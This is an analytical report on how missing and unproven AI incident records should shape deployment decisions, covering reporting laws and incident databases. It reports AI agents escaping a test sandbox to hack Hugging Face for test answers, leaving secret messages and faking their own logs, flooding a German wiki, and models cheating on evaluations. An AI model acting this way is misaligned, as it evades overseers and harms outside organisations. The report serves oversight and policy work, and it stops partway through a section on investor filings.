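# Weighing unreported and unproven AI failures in deployment decisions

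## How an AI failure can go missing before a deployment decision

A deployment decision determines who may use an AI system, for what purposes and under which conditions. At the companies that build these systems, a safety committee or a few named executives usually make this decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains the company's risk rules, has one section on who is responsible for managing risk and another on how staff detect, investigate and report serious safety incidents. A regulator may also have the power to attach conditions to a product or order it off the market.

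A deployment decision is seldom a simple yes or no. A deployment restriction is any limit on a system's use, from extra monitoring or narrower access to a pause or full withdrawal. A company can also limit how it handles a system before release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the developer Anthropic tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set new requirements for its testing partners after its models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests.

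Whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system will have some record of how it or its predecessors failed. The record may include the company's own logs and complaint files, reports from other firms, public incident databases, and press coverage. Some entries are accusations that nobody has checked. The record is also never complete, because some failures went unnoticed and people noticed others but did not report them. A good decision therefore depends partly on judging what is missing.

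### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted beyond what its operators had authorised. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Some events are both, such as when an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) enters a stranger's server without its operators' authorisation but does no damage.

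Organisations that collect AI incidents define them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains. It includes an entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm for an incident and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts this definition. A car that runs a red light and hits nobody is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition.

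People can even disagree about what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family.

Exposure is the number of uses, runs or people through which a failure could have occurred. A count of failures means little without it, because a dangerous system with few users and a fairly safe one with many can produce the same count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support. Their estimate rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in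 which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate per conversation fell by a little under half. They extrapolated from OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market and rate their confidence as medium, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the totals.

Exposure is much easier to measure in a controlled test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) singles out this report because it included a denominator, the total number of runs, which most incident reports lack.

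Recall is the share of real failures that a search or monitoring system finds. Under-reporting is the gap between the failures that occurred and those that reached a particular record. It can differ between records, since a failure can be in a company's log but missing from a regulator's file.

### The six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a failure has to pass, one after another, to enter a public incident database. To see how each filter works, suppose that a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent merges the files of two patients with the same name, and a retired woman in a small Portuguese town starts to receive half her usual dose of blood-pressure medicine.

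A failure first has to be detected. The woman feels unwell and blames the heat. If she never mentions it, she has been harmed but there is no record of the failure. Researchers at OpenAI describe how this can happen with chatbots, when users grow steadily more upset or discouraged over a conversation without ever reporting an error.

The next step is attribution, where somebody has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Her doctor spots the wrong dose at a check-up but assumes that a clerk mistyped it.

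The third filter is whether the failure gets recorded. Suppose the pharmacist does suspect the agent. Her correction to the dose overwrites the old entry, and the software deletes the agent's activity log after thirty days, so anyone who asks later has only her memory to rely on.

If the log survives, it still has to reach someone who will report it, which is the disclosure filter. The pharmacy chain and the software supplier own the log, and neither gains much by publishing it.

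Capture comes fifth. Even if the local newspaper runs a paragraph on the failure, a database still has to pick it up. The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in reports, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these people submit what they happen to read. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of how to monitor AI misbehaviour from public sources, adds that among technical failures in particular, databases fed by news favour those that are novel or emotive or that involve serious, measurable harm. A Portuguese-language case involving half a dose of a common drug does not fit any of these descriptions.

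The last filter is scope, which depends on the definitions above. If the woman had noticed the odd tablets and taken none, the case could qualify as a near harm in the AI Incident Database but would be at most a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

Modest losses at each filter compound quickly. If each of the first five filters passes 70% of the failures that reach it, then of 100 failures, about 70 remain after detection, 49 after attribution, 34 after recording, 24 after disclosure and 17 after capture. All 17 remain if the scope filter passes everything, but only 12 remain if it also passes 70%. The 70% figure is illustrative, but other pass rates can be multiplied in the same way, provided that each is a share of the failures that reached that filter.

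The same calculation shows why people in different positions see different records. A company's safety committee that reads the company's own logs is affected by only the first three filters, so in this example it could see 34 of 100 failures. A regulator who relies on companies' voluntary reports would see 24, and a member of the public searching a database would see 17. Fixing one filter also has a limited effect. Perfect detection, with everything else unchanged, would raise the public figure only from 17 to 24.

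Assuming a uniform 70% pass rate hides a worse problem, because the features that help a failure past one filter tend to help it past the next. Suppose instead that half of all failures are conspicuous and pass each of the five filters 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and pass each one 45% of the time. The average at the first filter is still 70%. About 40 of every 100 failures now reach the database, more than at a uniform 70%, but roughly 39 of them are conspicuous and only one is obscure. A decision-maker could read all 40 entries and learn almost nothing about the obscure half of failures.

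Mengesha and colleagues say that incident databases are likely to capture acute, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers who have the means to complain. As an example of a failure likely to be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared incidents with companies' risk disclosures, also warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms.

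### Four kinds of missing failure

Sorting missing failures by where they were lost helps whoever makes the deployment decision, because a remedy for one kind often does nothing for another.

Finding undetected failures takes a search, and the search can miss some. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in that set, dating from January. The first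 search found three of the four known cases, a recall of 75%. Its true recall could be lower, because there may be cases that no search has found.

When somebody detects a failure but does not record it, the remedy is better record-keeping and a rule about who must be told. At OpenAI, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, staff did not escalate warning signs that appeared in late May, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and evaluations resumed after a partial fix. The May signals may well survive in somebody's messages, but that would not have helped a committee meeting in June. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Ezell and colleagues propose more broadly that developers and the firms that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request.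 Their model is fields such as aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect near misses as well as accidents.

When a company has a record of a failure but has not reported it, what is missing is a duty to report or an outsider with the means to find out, not better logging. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that AI agents from OpenAI had filled a long-dormant German wiki for software developers with messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number at roughly 17,000 posts, while the researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, put it at about 18,000. The researchers worked from the wiki's edit history because the pages were gone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said that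 the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is a fair description, though OpenAI benefited from the lack of a standard. Lemieux and Abouzeid note more generally that the organisation that runs the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. Reporting laws address only part of this problem.

The remaining kind of failure is reported but never established. A failure is established when logs, an investigation or a formal finding confirm it; an unproven failure rests on some evidence but has no such confirmation. Public databases hold both. The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident begins with the word "alleged". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which indexes public reports of agent failures, cautions that its identifiers do not independently confirm every claim in a source, and discloses that its authors' employer sells security products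 for agents. The remedy is an investigation by someone with access to the evidence. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to give METR, an independent research organisation, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Where nobody can investigate, the decision-maker has to choose a standard of proof, meaning how likely a claim must be before they treat it as true. The usual standard in civil courts, the balance of probabilities, requires a claim to be more likely than not.

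The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even when the failure itself is established. In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted basing such strong claims on what the models wrote about themselves. The break-ins were never in doubt, but the new explanation strengthened the case for restricting the models as well as the test environment.

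### What "uncharged" can mean for an AI system

Lawyers call alleged wrongdoing "uncharged conduct" when no prosecutor has brought a charge for it, and courts have rules for when it may count against a person. The term is a poor fit for known or suspected AI failures that have led to no proceedings, because nobody can charge an AI system. A prosecutor can charge a person or a company, and a victim can sue the firm that ran the system. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that the vocabulary of crime implies intent and guilt, which AI systems do not have, and they prefer to call the systems deviant, meaning that the systems departed from a rule. For an AI system, "uncharged" can only mean that no court, regulator or investigation has made a finding.

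The absence of a finding about an AI failure should do little by itself to clear the system, because it may well be that nobody ever investigated. By contrast, when a prosecutor declines to charge a person, somebody has often at least looked at the file.

### Who was looking

The basic error in reading a record of AI failures is to treat an empty record as evidence of safety without asking who was looking for failures. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the standard problems with incident counts, noting that analysts treat sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. Under the illustrative filters, each failure has a 17% chance of reaching the database. If a system has failed five times, and each failure reaches the database independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that the database contains none of them.

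In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems, and no one at Anthropic knew until August. The search that uncovered the incident began only because another company's agents had caused a public scandal. Anyone who checked the record in spring would have found no sign of the break-in, because no one had yet reviewed the transcripts that showed it.

Finding no failures is stronger evidence that none occurred when the search is better. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That is much stronger evidence than the lack of known incidents in the spring, but only about failures involving internet access. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of that access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If a model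 had done something harmful without using the internet, its transcript would probably have been among the other 472 million.

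## What developers must report, and what silence means

The law requires reports of only some AI failures, so regulators' files have a gap that company logs do not. A decision-maker who learns from a regulator that nobody has reported a failure in a system should first find out whether the law required anyone to report one.

Let r be the probability that a certain failure, if it had happened, would have led to a report the decision-maker could see. If nobody reports failures that did not happen, finding no report multiplies the odds of the failure by 1 − r. Suppose a decision-maker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has broken into an outsider's network. If the law requires companies to report such break-ins and they mostly obey it, r might be 0.9, and finding no report lowers the chance to about 2%. If no law requires a report and only one company in twenty would volunteer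 one, the chance falls only to about 19%.

In the United States, federal law does little to raise r. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 found no broad federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But a developer that sees something alarming in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors, may have no clear duty to tell anyone, except under a few state laws.

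### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of event:

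- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

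A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

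The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

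Most everyday AI failures fall outside this law. In the earlier example, the pharmacy chain whose agent halved a woman's dose would not have to report the error to California, even if it operated there, because it did not train the model. The model's developer could reasonably argue that mixing up two patients' files is not a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither requires any reports in December 2026. The New York law's reporting section, *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing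 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from the reasonable belief. Both states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The duty to report incidents under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* should start in January 2027, the date that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives for the Act as a whole. The reporting section sets no later date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting in a sentence that begins with 1 January 2028, but in the Act that date applies to safety frameworks and independent audits. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have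 the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

New York and Illinois set a lower standard of proof than California. A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and a cautious lawyer could argue that discovery requires knowing that every part of the definition is met. In the other two states, a reasonable belief is enough. The lower standard does not change how grave the event must be.

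All three states also keep the reports confidential, so a journalist or customer who finds no report on a system cannot tell whether one exists. The first published summaries, which will be anonymised and aggregated, are due from January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. A regulator may know more than its incident reports contain, because large developers must regularly send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Victims of a failure can also file reports through a public portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

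### The European duties

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report "serious incidents". Broadly, these are events that lead to death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta declined. Signatories have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious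 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must also monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases for failures their own staff missed.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory to the Code must report when its model has caused, or is "reasonably suspected" to have caused, the harm in question.

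Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and their providers generally report to national authorities. A provider must report once it has established either a causal link between its system and the incident or a reasonable likelihood of one. As adopted in 2024, the article requires the report no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, does not cover the separate duty in Article 55.

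Suppose the woman on half her blood-pressure dose had suffered a stroke. Nobody could prove that the low dose caused it, because people on full doses have strokes too. If the law classed the prescription agent as high-risk, its provider would still have to report the stroke, because a causal link is reasonably likely. A report under Article 73 is therefore not a finding against the system, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat one as an admission of wrongdoing.

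Article 73 has little practical effect for now. In 2026 the EU postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, which include the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). These sections now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it is hard to see which providers it could bind before those dates.

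The same reform gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office now receives serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Anyone checking a chatbot's record in Europe may therefore need to ask the AI Office as well as the national authority.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

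The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how these definitions apply. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated test environment, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

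Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that OpenAI had to report this breach to California. Three of the four categories in the state's definition of a reportable incident require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The remaining category covers deceptive models, and an incident must meet every element of it to qualify.

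In July, it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive. They had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have just used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception grew stronger in late August, when the independent investigators whom OpenAI had let in reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log comes close to the plain meaning of subverting the monitoring that relies on it.

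Commentators disagree about how broadly the exclusion for evaluations applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour it refers to is deceiving the developer.

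The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control is the right type of event. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider this breach far short of that. They add that a "material" increase is difficult to define because most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm to some degree.

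Because the law requires a report only when every element is met, reporting is unlikely even when each element is arguable. A company's lawyers might estimate an 80% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the evaluation exclusion would not apply, and a 25% chance that it would find a materially increased catastrophic risk. If they treated the three as independent, they would conclude that there was a 16% chance that the law required a report. These numbers are illustrative, but a company that wanted to stay quiet would not need to stretch the law.

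California officials agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the investigators published their findings about faked logs, but his agency defended the threshold again afterwards. His statement is not a court ruling, and the state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the takeover of the German wiki or the later-disclosed break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems. At the 10 August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

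In California, r for this kind of break-in is therefore close to zero, apart from what companies volunteer. In July KQED warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within days. Google confirmed much later that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google confirmed this only when a newspaper asked.

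### What Brussels learned, and how

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, although it was not clearly required to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious property damage, so it arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

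Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to tests. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it could have defended its silence on either ground.

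The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The safety set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, but a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

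On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but Brussels still lacked the whole picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

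Her remark is the best available evidence on how far to trust an absence of reports at the AI Office, because she is the official in charge of the regime and was speaking about companies that were already reporting. She did not say which cases she meant. Some may have fallen outside the duty to report, and companies may have missed others or deliberately left them unreported. In each case, the incident would be missing from the AI Office's file.

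Press accounts disagree about whether the Commission has opened a formal investigation. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* in October that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that it had opened an investigation. Both rely on the same article, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), so they do not confirm each other. On 4 December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The replies had arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. So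 in early December 2026 the Commission was still gathering information and had not opened formal proceedings or found a breach of the Act. A decision-maker should not count the requests as a finding against either company.

### Should the triggers be wider?

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is reasonable because reporting takes time from the people trying to contain an incident, and Cal OES must review every report. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks, so a duty to report every broken rule could produce so many reports that they obscure the few cases that matter. Reports can also contain trade secrets or details of weaknesses that an attacker could use.

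Arnold and Llerena reply that the present reports are so brief that requiring more of them would add little burden. Companies could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account later, and report less urgent events periodically. Regulators could drop types of event from the list once they understood them well, and clear confidentiality rules would protect sensitive details. They also object that the current triggers make a developer determine whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident points to greater danger, before it has to report. Answering those questions often takes an investigation, which the report might have prompted.

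The worry that regulators would receive too many reports applies most to a duty to report every broken rule, and much less to a duty to report every known entry into an outsider's systems. Anthropic's searches of its transcripts found only four such entries. One company's past is a limited guide, since these entries may become more common as agents become more capable, but a regulator could handle many times that number.

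On 21 August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company had opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it. Its proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach but might not have covered the German wiki incident, in which the agents left messages and may not have taken anything confidential.

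OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition as narrow and its deadline as 15 days, which suggests that no amendment was in force by then. But a bill signed in the autumn would normally take effect in January, so anyone relying on SB 53 in 2027 should check the current text.

### Reading a missing report

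The table is for decision-makers who can see the regulator's file. Anyone else must also allow for reports that the regulator keeps confidential.

| Duty | What a missing report shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | No developer has told Cal OES of an event that it accepts is a critical safety incident | That the system never escaped a test or entered an outsider's systems |
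| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Nothing before that date; afterwards, that no developer has reported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | That no breach like Hugging Face's occurred, since the definition matches California's |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice (in force) | The provider has not reported a serious incident, perhaps because it doubts that the Act applies | That no incident occurred, since Brussels has learned of some from the press |
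| EU, Article 73 (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Almost nothing until then; afterwards, that no provider has reported an incident its system probably caused | That nobody suffered harm, since a provider cannot report harm it has not heard about |

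## How much public incident records leave out

People who cannot see a regulator's file or a developer's logs usually search the public incident databases. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, depend mostly on news articles. It is hard to estimate how many failures occur for each one recorded, and industries that have tried to do so for their own records have reached very different estimates.

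### How the databases fill up

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Some of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit filed two months after a death can become a second entry. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends that describe no particular event.

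Human editors check the reports that volunteers send to the AI Incident Database. This reduces duplicates, but the count still varies with how hard people search. The database's round-up for February to April 2026 listed 109 new entries (AI Incident Database, 2026). Some described recent events, but others were older incidents that the database had missed, especially ones covered outside the English-language press. The editor had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. Counting entries by the date they were added would make some of this extra searching look like a rise in failures.

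Neither method handles repeated failures well. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot with even a small error rate can affect thousands of people in much the same way, and news coverage will rarely lead to an entry for each of them. They also describe harms that show up only across a whole population, such as misinformation spread by a recommendation algorithm, where no single user may be able to tell that anything went wrong.

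Specialist catalogues draw on more sources but have their own biases. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and its main sample contains 336 cases in which an AI agent acted. Somebody suffered real harm in 24% of them. But a single security blog supplied 75 of the cases, none involving real harm, and without those the share rises to 31%. The 24% therefore depends heavily on how much security researchers publish, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone.

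### What a raw count mixes together

The number of failures in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

If the number of entries in a public incident record doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, it may be failing twice as often per use, or journalists may be covering its failures twice as often. A decision-maker usually cares most about the failure rate, which can't be worked out from the count without also knowing usage and press coverage.

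Driverless cars are a relatively easy case because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that driverless mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

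The mileage is the weaker half of this calculation. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 total by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using its share of the industry. For that share, they averaged Waymo's 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles is awkward when the aim is to calculate crashes per mile. The 2025 rate comes to about 4.4 if Waymo's share was 49% and about 7.5 if it was 68%. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement does not depend on which share is used.

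Nobody has to report failures of most AI systems, and the share that gets recorded can be tiny and can change over time. A constant share would cancel out when comparing one year with the next, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But media interest in AI and the databases' methods have both changed, which could change the share recorded.

### Chatbots and self-harm

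The same researchers' study of chatbots and self-harm, introduced in an earlier section, shows how far a database's count can differ from an estimate. The researchers also searched both databases for American cases that matched the estimate. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six concerned individual people, while three described safety tests and three described broader patterns. The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

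Their estimates for the same years, given earlier, were 2.4 million and 4 million conversations. The ratio of database entries to these estimates, about one in a million, is not the share of cases the databases catch. The entries about individuals mostly concern deaths or injuries, while the estimates count inadequate replies, many of which may have led to no injury. Nobody has measured what share of chatbot-related deaths reaches a database.

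The estimate combines three sets of figures:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were American. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include its competitors gives about 34 million American chatbot users a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to every chatbot in every week of both years.
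3. **Bad replies.** From OpenAI's test results they inferred that the default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The last step is the weakest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.15% and the test results, says the company chose test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If ordinary conversations are easier, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high. Another assumption biases the estimates downward, since the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the researchers were asking about anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

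The direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals. If the real failure rate had been a tenth of the test rate throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the rate per conversation would still have fallen by the same proportion. The size of that fall depends on how much the models improved, and the evidence on that varies. The researchers' figures imply that bad replies became 87% less common between early 2025 and the end of the year. But when clinicians rated difficult conversations for OpenAI, they found only 52% fewer bad answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Using the clinicians' figure from August onwards would raise the 2025 total to roughly 5 million and reduce the estimated fall in the failure rate from nearly a half to a little over a quarter.

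Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that the harm rate fell while exposure rose. To test this, they assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" (rate and exposure both rising) 9.8%, and no clear classification 31.6%. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements, so the 58.6% is not a measured probability, but it modestly supports the view that chatbots became safer per conversation.

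Annual totals also don't show the rate at the end of the year, which a safety committee meeting in early 2026 would most want to know. On the researchers' assumptions, about four-fifths of the bad conversations in 2025 took place before August, when the first of the improved models arrived. The annual figure would therefore make a restriction look more urgent than the December rate would. The committee would still need to check whether the December rate holds outside OpenAI's tests.

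### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Two 2026 studies searched these companies' filings for AI incidents already in public databases.

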